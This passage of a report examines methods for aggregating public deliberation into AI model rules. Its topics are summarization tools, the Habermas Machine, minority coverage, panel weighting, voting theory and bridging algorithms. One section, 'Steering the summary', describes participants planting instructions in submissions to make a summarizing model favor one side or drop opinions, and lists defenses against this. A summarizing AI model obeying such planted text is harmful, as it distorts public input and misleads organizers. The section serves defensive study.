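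Other critics objected to the form of the result. Courant argued that by not ranking the proposals, the synthesis hid the most popular ones and let the government decide what would come of the debate. Fondation Jean-Jaurès (2025) published a complaint that the early analyses missed people's reasoning and values, and so gave little insight into the social conflict behind the answers. The critics who made this complaint had developed their own AI tool for such material, so they had an interest in finding the earlier work inadequate.

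The organizers had several answers to doubts about the process. OpinionWay pointed out that it had worked under government rules and the supervision of independent guarantors, and that anyone could download the data. The official note on methods mentioned systematic human checks. In April 2019 the minister for digital affairs promised to publish all the data and methods, but said that some of the software was proprietary. Bellet and colleagues could not have done their study without the open data, but two years later they still had no code, no full description of the method and no record of which answer had gone into which category. Participants therefore couldn't check how their own answers had been classified. Bellet and colleagues complained that outsiders could not tell whether the companies' work was biased, though they did not claim that it was.

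### The Conference on the Future of Europe

The European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, held in 2021 and 2022, came closer to combining separate bodies. Four panels of about 200 people each, chosen by lottery, made recommendations. A plenary of politicians, citizens and other representatives then turned these and other material into 49 proposals. An online platform in 24 languages also fed into the process. It received 48,530 contributions (18,955 ideas, 22,570 comments and 7,005 events), according to Kantar Public's *Multilingual Digital Platform of the Conference on the Future of Europe* (2022).

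Kantar's researchers read the ideas and event reports and grouped them by hand within fixed topics, using a clustering tool to help find similar ideas in different languages. They ordered the themes roughly by how often each came up, but also included issues that only a few people had raised if they added a new perspective. Under this rule, the report would have included M even if only one local meeting had raised it, whereas the method used for the Grand Débat could easily have left it unclassified.

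A view could be included without much detail. Kantar's executive summary mentions that nuclear energy "has prompted a divisive debate" and that some contributors objected to EU interference in the internal affairs of member states. Readers can't tell from this how many people disagreed or what their best argument was. A summary like this might have reduced M to half a sentence about "some contributors" who worry about traditional knowledge.

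Kantar warns that the contributions don't represent the views of Europeans as a whole, and that the analysis aims for breadth rather than quantities. That is a fair caution against reading it as a poll, but it doesn't fully address the risk of manipulation, because the order of the themes still depended on how often people raised them, and an organized campaign can raise the same idea many times. Kantar also counts a report from a meeting as one contribution, just like a comment from one person, so the totals don't show how many people supported a theme.

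### Clustering and summary tools

Language models can do most of the six steps. In Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the non-profit AI Objectives Institute, a model extracts claims from comments or transcripts, and the software groups them by topic in an interactive report. Readers can trace a claim to the quotations it came from. Sensemaker, from Google's Jigsaw unit, is designed for statements that participants have voted on. A model sorts the statements into topics, and the votes determine which ones the tool summarizes as common ground and which as points of difference.

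How these tools present M depends on the input organizers provide. If Talk to the City receives comments from all 500 participants, the supporters of M will probably form a visible group. If it receives only the five panel reports, M is one claim from one source. If Sensemaker receives votes from every panel, it would probably list M as a point of difference. That is accurate, but a reader who only wants the common ground will skip it. People have mostly used these tools on comments from individuals, so there is little evidence of how well they work on reports that are already summaries.

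### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine goes beyond summarizing and writes a statement that the members of a group are likely to endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. It works in rounds:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
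2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner. The machine repeats this to produce several finalists.
5. The members rank the finalists themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's statement.
6. Each member writes a critique of it, and the machine drafts revised statements, which go through the same selection.

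The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs and counts how many members prefer each one. If one draft beats all the others, it wins. Majorities can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In that case the method compares chains of victories, where a chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. The winner is a draft whose strongest chain to every rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. Identical drafts don't split the vote under this rule, which is useful when a model produces many similar texts. But the rule favors majorities, and Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, would replace it with one that gives minorities a proportional veto.

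In the best-known experiment, Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a promised bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional mediator. In other groups, about two thirds of members preferred the revised statement to the first. Groups also moved closer to agreement. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. This didn't happen in a comparison group whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

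To measure minorities' influence, Tessler and colleagues converted the texts into numbers and placed each one on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. They calculated how far the group statement lay from the majority's position toward the minority's. On average, 29% of members were in the minority, and their weight in the first statements was 0.29, in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, it rose to 0.36.

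That is encouraging, but it is an average, so some groups may have ignored their minority. A position on a line also doesn't show whether the minority's reasons were included. Outside raters found no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human ones in whether they included the minority view. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) nevertheless cites the experiment as evidence that the machine did better. The smallest possible minority in a group of five is 20%, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to one person in a hundred.

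Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to be representative of Britain. Its small groups all discussed the same nine questions, and on five of those questions there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. But nobody merged the groups' statements into one, so even this experiment combined only the views of individuals within each group.

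Organizers could try using the machine on panels by treating each panel's report as one member's opinion. Panel 5 would then count as one of five opinions, whatever its size. The second model would have to predict how a whole panel would rank each draft, which it wasn't trained to do. A draft that included M might still win if the other panels didn't strongly object. A more likely winner is a statement like "the assistant should treat sacred traditions with respect", which all five panels could endorse but which doesn't settle whether the assistant may recite a funeral song.

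*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more general objection from Volpe, that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, didn't think deliberation should be steered toward consensus. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They argue that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a settled disagreement. This is a reasonable defense of the statement as a record, but it helps less with a model specification, because somebody still has to turn the disagreement into a rule.

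Later projects have changed different parts of the design. *Habermolt* (2026) starts from the observation that participants still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops, which limits how many will take part. OpenAI has used a model to draft changes to its rules from public input.

### How well models cover minority views

The most detailed test of summaries so far is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which compared 18 models. In its study of minorities, each model summarized 1,000 opinions on a question, and a separate scoring model rated how well the summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. The researchers identified minorities in two ways, by asking people whether their opinion differed from most Americans' and by using software to find opinions with unusual content.

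| Question | How the minority was identified | Lower score for minority opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff policy | People's own judgment | up to 0.08 |
| How AI changes life | People's own judgment | about 0.02 |
| Tariff policy | Unusual content | 0.03 on average |
| How AI changes life | Unusual content | 0.04 on average |

When the researchers drew groups of the same size at random, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so unequal group sizes do not explain the gaps. The gaps are more substantial than they look, because the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only about 0.07 in overall score. However, the scoring model is imprecise. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.48 with those of human judges, although the best general-purpose model reached only about 0.20.

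The study doesn't break its results down by the size of the minority, which is what an organizer would most want to know. The software flagged about a tenth of the opinions as unusual, so the figures are weak evidence about a view held by one person in a hundred. Smaller groups plausibly do worse. The researchers think the gap on tariffs was large because few people reported being in a minority on that topic.

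The people who felt they were in a minority were rarely the ones who had written unusual comments. Many people who felt isolated had written something ordinary, such as that they weren't sure what tariffs would do, while someone who wrote an unusual comment about using AI to brew kombucha didn't feel part of a minority. Checking a summary by asking participants whether they felt outnumbered could therefore miss the rarest ideas. Members of panel 5 might not feel outnumbered either, because nearly everyone in the room agreed with them.

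Scores rose until the models had about 100 opinions to summarize and then leveled off. One response would be to summarize each panel separately and then combine the summaries. But if the summaries of panels 1 to 4 omit M, the final text will present M as a purely local matter.

One fault, sensitivity to the order of opinions, seems to have been reported by mistake. The study lists it among its findings, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) repeats it, but the study's own test found no meaningful effect of order.

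A summary can also include a minority's views and still hide the disagreement. Gudiño-Rosero built software agents from the records of Swiss members of parliament and had the agents of each party write joint statements. These statements covered more of the views within a party than its press releases did, though mainly for parties of the left and center. But Gudiño-Rosero warns that such a statement may present a minority's concern as part of a unified party position, so voters no longer see that the party is divided.

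Researchers are trying to correct the omissions by adding a step before drafting. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) proposes explicitly combining the beliefs first, so that the model doesn't have to resolve conflicts while it writes. It also reports that an earlier technique, in which the model first estimates how common each opinion is, improved coverage of minority opinions in larger models but was less reliable in smaller ones. For panels with recorded votes, organizers could give the model the actual counts instead.

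### Steering the summary

Participants can try to manipulate a model's summary by putting instructions in their submissions, such as to favor one side or ignore certain opinions, and the model may follow them. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks using questions and opinions from the Habermas Machine experiment, and found standard models widely vulnerable. The attacks worked best when opinion was almost evenly divided, which is also when a summary matters most. Rule R, with 52% support in three panels, is such a case.

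A combination of three defenses reduced the problem substantially: screening submissions for hidden instructions, converting opinions into a structured form, and giving the model additional training. Gudiño-Rosero cautions that better detectors may lead to more sophisticated attacks. These experiments dealt with individual submissions in small groups. With a few dozen panel reports, organizers can use a simpler defense and have people read every report in full before a model processes it. That takes much more work with hundreds of community assemblies, and a host who writes a report alone could add an instruction without the members knowing.

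Whoever writes the prompt has more power than any participant. A model told to summarize the main points will probably drop M, while one told to list every distinct concern, including those from a single panel, will probably keep it. Both instructions sound neutral. An organizer could also try twenty prompts and publish the summary they like best. To prevent this, organizers can publish the prompt and model name before the reports arrive, and give the material to an outside group to repeat the synthesis. Human analysts can't produce twenty versions in an afternoon, but they have the same power when they choose categories, as the missing heading in the Grand Débat shows.

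### Checks on a synthesis

Links from each claim to its source let readers catch invented or distorted claims, but they don't reveal omissions, because a concern left out of the summary has no link. Organizers can make omissions visible by also publishing each panel's report with every passage either linked to the statement it contributed to or marked as unused. Bellet and colleagues similarly recommended publishing the category of every Grand Débat answer and letting participants report errors.

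Links to participants' own words may also affect whether people accept a result they dislike. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 181 people faced decisions that went against their preferences. Participants who could explore a map of other people's positions and listen to recordings of the experiences behind them saw the decisions as more legitimate than the other participants did. This is a good reason to keep participants' own words attached to a synthesis. But a moving recording could also make a bad synthesis seem legitimate, so the effect is not evidence of accuracy.

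Repeating the summary independently shows how much the result depends on the analyst. If three teams produce three different lists, nobody should treat any one of them as what the panels said. Agreement between summaries is less informative than disagreement, especially when models wrote them. On the tariff and AI questions, all 18 models represented self-described minorities less well than other people, so several models could easily agree on a list that omits M. People who have read the reports themselves should write at least one of the repeat summaries.

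A minority report bypasses the summarizer. Panel 5, or the 20 members of panel 1 who supported M, could write a page that goes to the developer unedited. Such reports require few resources and are hard for outsiders to manipulate, but they only help people who know they are in the minority and are organized enough to write. Organizers would also need to limit the length of reports or require a minimum level of support, so that the developer doesn't receive hundreds of pages.

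Having participants approve the synthesis is the best-supported check on it, since participants' critiques in the Habermas Machine experiment raised the minority's weight in the group statement from 0.29 to 0.36. If all participants vote on whether the synthesis is fair, however, the majority can approve a text that misrepresents one panel. The people who raised a concern should therefore confirm its wording. Their approval should cover only the description of their own view, so that a single panel can't hold up the whole result. Since panels usually disband after their last meeting, organizers would have to ask a few members in advance to stay available and pay them for their time.

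## Counting and weighting panels

Once panels have voted on the same statements, organizers can combine the results with arithmetic. They still have to decide whether to count panels or people, and how much weight to give each panel. In the five-panel example, rule R, the ban on political opinions, has majority support in three of the five panels but the support of only 33.2% of participants.

### Majorities of majorities

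A rule can win with even less support than that. If organizers count panels, a rule needs just over half the members of just over half the panels, and it can do without everybody else. With k equal panels of n members, where k and n are odd, the smallest winning share of participants is

(k + 1)(n + 1) / 4kn.

If each panel decides by majority and counts once, a rule can win most panels with the support of only 30.3% of participants in five panels of 101 people, or 25.5% in 101 such panels. With many large panels, this minimum approaches 25%, so a rule with almost 75% support can lose. The minimum can be much lower if the panels are unequal in size. For example, a rule backed by six people in each of three ten-person panels can win with 18 supporters among 2,030 people, even if everyone in the other two panels of 1,000 opposes it.

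### What is lost when panels report only their winners

Panels sometimes choose among several options, such as six wordings of one rule. If each panel passes on only its favorite, the final choice can be far worse for participants than the best option. Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris (2019) calculate how much worse it can be in *The distortion of distributed voting*. In their model, every participant divides one unit of value among m options, and an option's social welfare is the total value that participants give it. Each of k panels of equal size picks a winner, and the option that wins the most panels wins overall. The distributed distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best option's welfare to the winner's.

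They prove that it is 1 + mk/2 if each panel picks the option with the highest total value among its members. If each panel picks the option with the most first choices, it is 1 + 3m²k/4. For five panels and six wordings, the figures are 16 and 136. The 16 comes from a case like this:

- The members of panel 1 are almost indifferent. They give each wording about a sixth of their value, with slightly more for wording A.
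- The members of panel 2 give all their value to wording B.
- The members of panels 3 to 5 give almost half their value to B and slightly more than half to another wording, a different one in each panel.

Five wordings have each won one panel, and A may win the tie-break. With 100 people in each panel, A has a welfare of about 17 and B about 267. The panels' verdicts don't show that panel 1 hardly cared or that three other panels nearly chose B. The loss grows with the number of options because an indifferent panel then gives its winner less value. It also grows with the number of panels because each new one can add people who like B without adding a win for B. Even without a tie, the ratio can reach 13 when B wins no panel. Counting first choices causes a larger loss because it also discards the strength of preferences within each panel.

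A cleverer way of combining the winners wouldn't help much. In *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting*, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2023) prove that no deterministic second-stage rule can improve on growth of order mk, provided that a panel always picks an option all its members rank first. If the panels know only their members' rankings, the order is m²k. Some lotteries avoid the loss from grouping entirely. For example, organizers could draw one participant at random and adopt that person's favorite. The odds are the same if they first draw a panel, with probability proportional to its size, and then draw one of its members. This rule gives nobody a reason to lie, but few people would accept a model specification chosen at random.

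These large ratios depend on letting people's values follow any pattern. *Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting* (Abam, Kareshki and colleagues, 2025) instead treats disagreement as distance, as in the earlier results on how well one panel can decide for a population. The worst case then stays below a fixed limit, however many panels or options there are. For average distance, the best rule that doesn't use chance has a distortion somewhere between 7 and 11. Choosing the final winner at random lowers this to 5 − 2/k, where k is the number of panels, or 4.6 for five panels.

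Typical losses may be much smaller. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues ran simulations with ratings of eight jokes by 100 people at a time. When they divided the people at random into five panels that each picked the joke with the most first choices, average distortion was only 3.7% higher than with a single pool. But when they kept the worst of 100 random groupings, the best joke had on average almost five times the winner's welfare. Panels drawn by lottery from one population resemble the random groupings, so they may lose little by reporting only winners. Community panels, whose members share a history or a place, are riskier. Nobody has run this comparison on panels about AI, and taste in jokes probably doesn't cluster by community the way views on sacred knowledge do.

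Unlike a head count, welfare includes how much people care, which could help a minority. Panel 5 may care far more about M, the rule protecting sacred knowledge, than the other panels care about being able to request a funeral song. Organizers could measure this by giving everyone the same number of points to divide among the statements. That limits exaggeration but doesn't prevent it, because people can still put all their points on the statement where they expect a close result.

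### Equal, population and square-root weights

Two panels of 100 may speak for very different numbers of people. Suppose panels 1 to 4 each represent 20 million people and panel 5 represents a community of 50,000. Organizers could weight each panel's percentage equally, by the population it represents, or by the square root of that population:

| Weights | Panel 5's share of the weight | Weighted support for M | Weighted support for R |
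|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 35% | 33.2% |
| Square root | 1.2% | 20.9% | 39.8% |
| Population | 0.06% | 20.0% | 40.2% |

M ranks above R under some weights and below it under others, but neither rule reaches half under any of the three weightings. To pass, M would need panel 5 to carry 40% of the total weight. Weighting is therefore a poor way to protect a very small community, because a weight large enough to pass M would also let that community nearly decide every other question.

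Equal weights make sense if each panel represents a community with its own standing, just as each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly. The World Wide Views consultation on biodiversity gave each meeting the same weight within its country and each country the same weight in the world total, however many people took part, according to its *Further information on the results*. Population weights treat the people represented as equals, so a resident of a small country counts for no more than a resident of a large one.

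The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed square-root weights in 1946 for the UN General Assembly. He hoped, as *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* recounts, that the UN would develop into a kind of federal world government. The argument for his rule is about each person's chance of deciding the outcome:

1. Suppose a community has N people who each vote yes or no as if by tossing a coin. The chance that one person's vote decides the community's verdict is about √(2/πN), so it falls with the square root of N.
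2. If there are many communities and none dominates, the chance that one community's verdict decides the overall result is roughly proportional to its weight.
3. A person's chance of deciding the overall result is therefore proportional to the weight divided by √N. It is equal for everybody if the weight is proportional to √N.

In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) instead look for the weights that make people best off in total. They assume that each country's representative votes yes or no and that only this vote is known. The best rule uses each vote to estimate how much the country's people would gain or lose from the proposal, then adds up the estimates. If everyone cares equally, a country's weight should equal the expected number of its people who agree with the vote minus the expected number who disagree. For example, if 62% of a country is expected to agree with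 its representative and 38% to disagree, its weight is 24% of its population.

How the surplus grows with population depends on how opinions cluster. Barberà and Jackson divide each country into blocks of people who always agree, and assume that different blocks decide independently. If blocks are the same size everywhere, a large country has more of them, their disagreements partly cancel out, and the surplus grows roughly with the square root of population. If every country has the same number of blocks, a large country has bigger blocks, and the surplus is proportional to population. So the same principle can justify Penrose's weights in the first case and population weights in the second.

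Population weights can do badly when opinions are independent. In Barberà and Jackson's smallest example, two countries have one person each and a third has three. Population weights let the third country decide every vote, so total expected utility is 1.5. Giving each country one vote raises it to 1.75, because the final decision goes against the majority of the five people less often.

The threshold for adopting a proposal is derived separately from the weights. If people who prefer the status quo care γ times as much as people who want change, the proposal should need γ/(γ + 1) of the total weight, or two thirds when γ = 2. For an AI rule, a high threshold has the same drawback as a veto, because it favors the model's existing behavior.

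The main objection to square-root weights is that people in a community don't vote independently. If they did, large electorates would have much closer elections than small ones, with percentage margins shrinking in proportion to N^−0.5. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) found an exponent of about −0.16 for US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. Margins in US legislative elections and European national elections also barely depended on the size of the electorate. This is because regional and national swings move many voters together. When they removed the national swing from the presidential data and shuffled congressional districts among the states, the exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what Penrose's rule assumes. They conclude that population weights are "basically fair".

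Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) reports that population weights quickly do better once people in the same constituency have positively correlated preferences. Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, use physics models of interacting particles to represent voters who influence one another. They calculate the weights that minimize the average gap between a council's vote and the public's, which they call the democracy deficit. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) also derives weights that minimize this gap. These weights depend on how strongly voters in each group influence one another, and an organizer with five new panels on AI has no voting history from which to estimate that influence.

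Most of this problem disappears if the panels report percentages. The weights proposed by Penrose and by Barberà and Jackson are for councils that see only each member's yes or no. Organizers who know that R had 52% support in panels 1 to 3 can estimate the actual surplus instead of using an expected one. If everyone who didn't support R counts as an opponent, the populations represented by panels 1 to 3 have a combined surplus of about 2.4 million people in favor, while the population represented by panel 4 has a surplus of 18 million against. Adding up these surpluses gives the same verdict as averaging the percentages with population weights. The case for square-root weights is therefore weak for deliberative panels, which usually record their votes.

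### Precision and population

A panel's size affects how precisely it measures opinion, but not how many people it represents. A panel of 1,000 people from a small country gives a better estimate of that country's opinion than a panel of 100 would, but both represent the same population.

Researchers who combine scientific studies have a standard weight for precision. In the version that *Meta-Analytic Methodology for Basic Research* calls a random effects model, each study measures a somewhat different true value. Applied to panels, the weight is

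1 / (s²/n + t²),

where s² is the variance of opinion within a panel, n is the panel's size and t² is the variance of true opinion between panels. For a yes-or-no vote, s² is at most 0.25. Suppose it is 0.25 and t is 0.15, so that the panels' true levels of support typically differ from their average by about 15 percentage points. A panel of 100 then gets a weight of 40 and a panel of 1,000 gets about 44, only 10% more. Extra members tell us more about their own panel but nothing about how the other panels differ. If t were zero, all the panels would be measuring the same opinion, and the larger panel would get ten times the weight.

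The weighted average estimates the opinion of a typical panel, not the public. To estimate public support, an analyst should estimate support in each community, then weight the communities by population. The precision of each estimate then affects the margin of error but not how much each community counts.

The same model can improve the estimate for a single panel by partial pooling, which moves each panel's result toward the overall average and moves small panels the most. This can hide a minority concern. With the variances above and an average of 35%, partial pooling would lower the estimate of panel 5's support for M from 95% to 89%. If panel 5 had only ten members and all supported M, the estimate would fall from 100% to about 66%. This adjustment is reasonable if the panels are interchangeable and the unusual result could be luck, but it is a mistake if organizers already know why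 panel 5 differs. Organizers should publish the unadjusted figure as well.

An analyst can also influence the result through t. The larger t is, the more equal the weights are, and the more small panels count relative to large ones. Five panels are too few to estimate t well, so organizers should choose the method for setting it before they see the votes.

### Voting on reasons and voting on rules

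Panels often give reasons as well as verdicts, and each reason for a rule can be accepted by a majority of panels even when a majority rejects the rule. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analyzed this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, in 2002. Suppose three other panels, A, B and C, consider whether an assistant should decline to recite recorded ritual songs. They all agree that it should decline only if reciting the songs harms the community and the assistant can reliably recognize them.

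| Panel | Does reciting harm the community? | Can the assistant recognize the songs? | Adopt the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each panel's votes are consistent with one another, the majority votes across panels are not. Organizers could combine the panels' votes on the premises and adopt the rule, or combine their votes on the conclusion and reject it.

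Voting on premises produces a rule with reasons that the developer can use in training, but two of the three panels rejected that rule. Voting on the conclusion respects their verdicts, but a document containing all three majority views would contradict itself. The drafters would have to leave out at least one premise or record that the panels rejected the rule for different reasons.

Voting on premises is also easier to manipulate. If panel B cares only about stopping the rule, it can falsely deny that reciting the songs causes harm. The harm premise then fails two to one, and the rule fails with it. When panels vote directly on the rule, B can't gain by misreporting its view. Whoever lists the premises also has power, since adding a third condition gives opponents another chance to defeat the rule.

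In this example, the developer can do better than choose between the two methods by testing whether an assistant can recognize the songs, since that is a factual question. The panels then need to decide only about harm, and the community that owns the songs has the most relevant knowledge. Majority voting gives panel C's view the same weight as the community's, so a minority with direct experience can still lose on the premise that concerns it most.

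List and Pettit proved that the dilemma extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of collective views if it accepts any consistent individual views on two premises and their conjunction, treats all participants alike, and decides each proposition by the same formula, using only the votes on that proposition. Voting on the premises avoids this result because it doesn't count votes on the conclusion. Participants can also avoid it by discussing the contradiction and changing their minds.

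### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two older theorems have a reputation for showing that fair voting is impossible. Their actual claims are narrower. Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951, concerns methods that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. As Flanigan and Volić state it, no such method can meet three conditions together:

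- No single voter's strict preferences always prevail.
- If everybody ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how voters order those two.

If five panels rank six wordings of a rule, no formula for merging the rankings can meet these three conditions for every possible set of rankings: if every panel prefers one wording to another, the merged ranking does too; no single panel always determines the result; and the order of any two wordings depends only on how the panels rank those two. In practice, organizers usually give up the third, so adding or removing a wording that nobody expects to win can change the order of the others. Whoever draws up the list of wordings can take advantage of this.

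Organizers can still hold a yes-or-no vote on each rule, because the theorem doesn't cover choices between only two options. It also doesn't apply directly to pooled support in the five-panel example, where people approve any number of statements instead of ranking them. The theorem assumes that voters may hold any combination of rankings. If the wordings run along one scale, from "never recite the songs" to "recite them on request", and everyone prefers wordings closer to their own ideal, the median voter's favorite beats every other wording in a head-to-head vote. Combining panels can still miss that wording. If each panel reports only its median member's favorite, the median of those reports may have little more than a quarter of all participants on one side of it.

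Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in the 1970s. It covers rules that pick one winner from rankings, without using chance, when at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking. Any such rule either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting. The theorem doesn't cover majority votes between two options or lotteries like the random draw of one participant. Choosing the median voter's favorite on a single scale also avoids rewarding misreporting, because voters can't pull the result closer to their own position by exaggerating it.

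The theorem implies that opportunities for manipulation exist, but not that they are common or easy to find. One person among 500 can rarely change the result, whereas a panel that casts one of five votes often can, so merging panel rankings gives delegates or hosts more reason to misreport than individual participants have. Removing every such incentive can greatly reduce welfare. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris show that if panels choose their winners without randomness and nobody can gain by lying, the worst-case loss of welfare grows in proportion to the number of participants times the number of options.

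### Redrawing the panels

When panels count as units, whoever decides their boundaries can change the result without changing a single vote. An organizer who could regroup the 500 people in the example into five new panels of 100 could reverse the verdict on any of the three rules:

- Q, which asks for the main positions on contested questions, has 350 supporters. It could get exactly 50 votes in three panels and all 100 in the other two. Exactly half isn't a majority, so a rule with 70% support would fail.
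- R has 166 supporters. Spread evenly, they would be about a third of every panel, and R would lose in all five.
- M has 175 supporters. With 58 in each of three panels, M would win.

Someone could also change the result by merging existing panels. If panels 1 to 3 became one panel of 300, R would have a majority in only one of the three remaining panels. Such a merger could look innocent, for example if panels 1 to 3 were all in the same country.

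Organizers can prevent this by assigning people to panels at random. Each panel will then resemble the whole group, and a rule that a third of people support will almost never win a panel of 100. But M would lose in all five panels, and no panel's result would show that one community supports it almost unanimously. Random assignment therefore reduces manipulation but hides minority concerns, unless organizers also record which community each person belongs to.

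Good panel boundaries don't always exist. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues construct cases in which the option with the highest welfare loses however one divides the people into equal panels. Smaller panels aren't a general solution either. Barberà and Jackson point out that a single panel of everybody and panels of one person each both amount to direct democracy, while the divisions in between can lose welfare, by amounts that don't steadily rise or fall as panels get smaller.

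Another safeguard is to require a majority of panels as well as a majority of participants. Barberà and Jackson describe a similar rule in the draft EU constitution of 2003, which required 55% of the countries and 65% of the population. Under such a rule, redrawing panels can't get R adopted on 33.2% support, though it could still block Q. Like a veto, a double majority can help a minority block a rule if the minority is numerous in enough panels, but panel 5 would find it harder to get M adopted.

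The simplest fix is to report individual votes. Pooled support stays the same however organizers divide the same participants into panels, so M has 175 supporters whether panel 5 is one panel or ten. Anonymous ballots that keep each person's votes together are more useful than totals because they show whether the 80 supporters of M outside panel 5 agree with one another on other rules. Analysts need that information to calculate bridging scores, which are higher for rules supported by groups that usually disagree, and to test for justified representation, which requires a set of rules to include something for every large enough group.

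Publishing ballots doesn't correct a biased list of questions, and pooled support still changes if someone recruits 200 more people from one side. Organizers therefore need to publish the population each panel represents and how they chose its members, so that others can apply population weights. Small panels also raise a privacy problem. Only five members of panel 5 didn't support M, and neighbors might recognize them if their full ballots include age and gender. It would be safer to publish the votes without personal details and let an independent auditor check the complete records.

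## Bridging algorithms: rewarding support across groups

Bridging ranks statements by their support across groups that usually disagree, so a large group can't get a rule adopted by numbers alone. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to YourView, an Australian policy forum that used it in 2012. Bridging became well known through Polis and through Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. Nearly all the evidence concerns individuals who voted within one process. A series of dialogues among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders comes closest to bridging between separate communities.

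### The lowest support in any group

The simplest version, max-min agreement, needs groups that somebody has defined in advance. It scores a statement s by its support in the least favorable group:

a_min(s) = the lowest value of a(s, G) over all groups G,

where a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with s. With the five panels as groups, rule Q (describe the main positions) scores 0.70, rule R (never state a political view) scores 0.05 and rule M (protect sacred knowledge) scores 0.20. If a rule needs the support of at least half of every panel, only Q passes.

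Bridging therefore blocks R, which had a majority in three panels, because panels 4 and 5 hardly support it. But it also drops M, which 95% of panel 5 supports. M's score is 0.20, and it would be the same if only 20% of panel 5 supported M.

Regrouping the participants can't help M either. As long as the groups cover everybody, M can't score more than its pooled support of 35%, because pooled support is a weighted average of support in the separate groups, and the lowest figure in an average is never above the average. Any rule that fails a vote of all participants will therefore also fail a max-min test with the same threshold. This kind of bridging can let a minority veto a rule it doesn't want, but it can't help a minority pass its own.

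*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for redesigning social media, treats these as separate goals. It uses "bridging" for finding what communities have in common and "balancing", which is what M needs, for giving each community a fair share of attention.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several methods of selecting small sets of opinions from American dialogues about protest, counting the participants who agreed with none of the selected opinions. On controversial questions, bridging across political groups selected the opinions with the broadest agreement. It left fewer people unrepresented than picking the most popular opinions did, but usually more than methods designed for proportional representation. A second dataset, from a virtual British assembly, gave similar results.

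Chance alone also lowers the minimum as organizers add panels. Suppose true support for Q is 70% everywhere. The lowest result among five panels of 100 people will average about 65%, and the lowest among 100 such panels about 58%. A fixed threshold therefore becomes harder to pass as a program grows. Small panels make this worse because their results vary more, yet each can block a proposal as easily as a large one. Under the proportional veto core, by contrast, a group's blocking power depends on its size.

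### Polis and its consensus score

Polis, the platform that Anthropic used for Collective Constitutional AI, doesn't need predefined groups because it computes them from the votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, by the nonprofit that maintains Polis, outlines the method. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, adds details from the source code and from 119 past conversations. The software works as follows:

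1. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on one statement at a time.
2. The software arranges the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which participants differ most.
3. It sorts participants into groups with a method called k-means, which puts each person with the nearest of k centers, moves each center to the middle of its group, and repeats.
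4. It tries different numbers of groups, from two to five, and prefers the number that separates them most clearly.
5. For each group, it estimates the chance that a random member would agree with a statement, as (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2).
6. It multiplies these estimates across the groups to get the statement's consensus score.

Adding 1 and 2 in step 5 keeps a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that multiplying lets even one small group prevent a statement from scoring high if the group is united against it.

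The same formula can be applied to the five panels, counting everybody who didn't support a rule as disagreeing:

| Rule | Pooled support | Lowest panel | Polis formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 70% | 0.70 | 0.163 |
| R | 33.2% | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| M | 35% | 0.20 | 0.0017 |

Unlike the minimum, the product rises with panel 5's support for M. Raising that support from 20% to 95% makes M's score about 4.6 times as high. But a bland rule supported by half of every panel would score 0.031, about 18 times as much as M.

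### The Community Notes model

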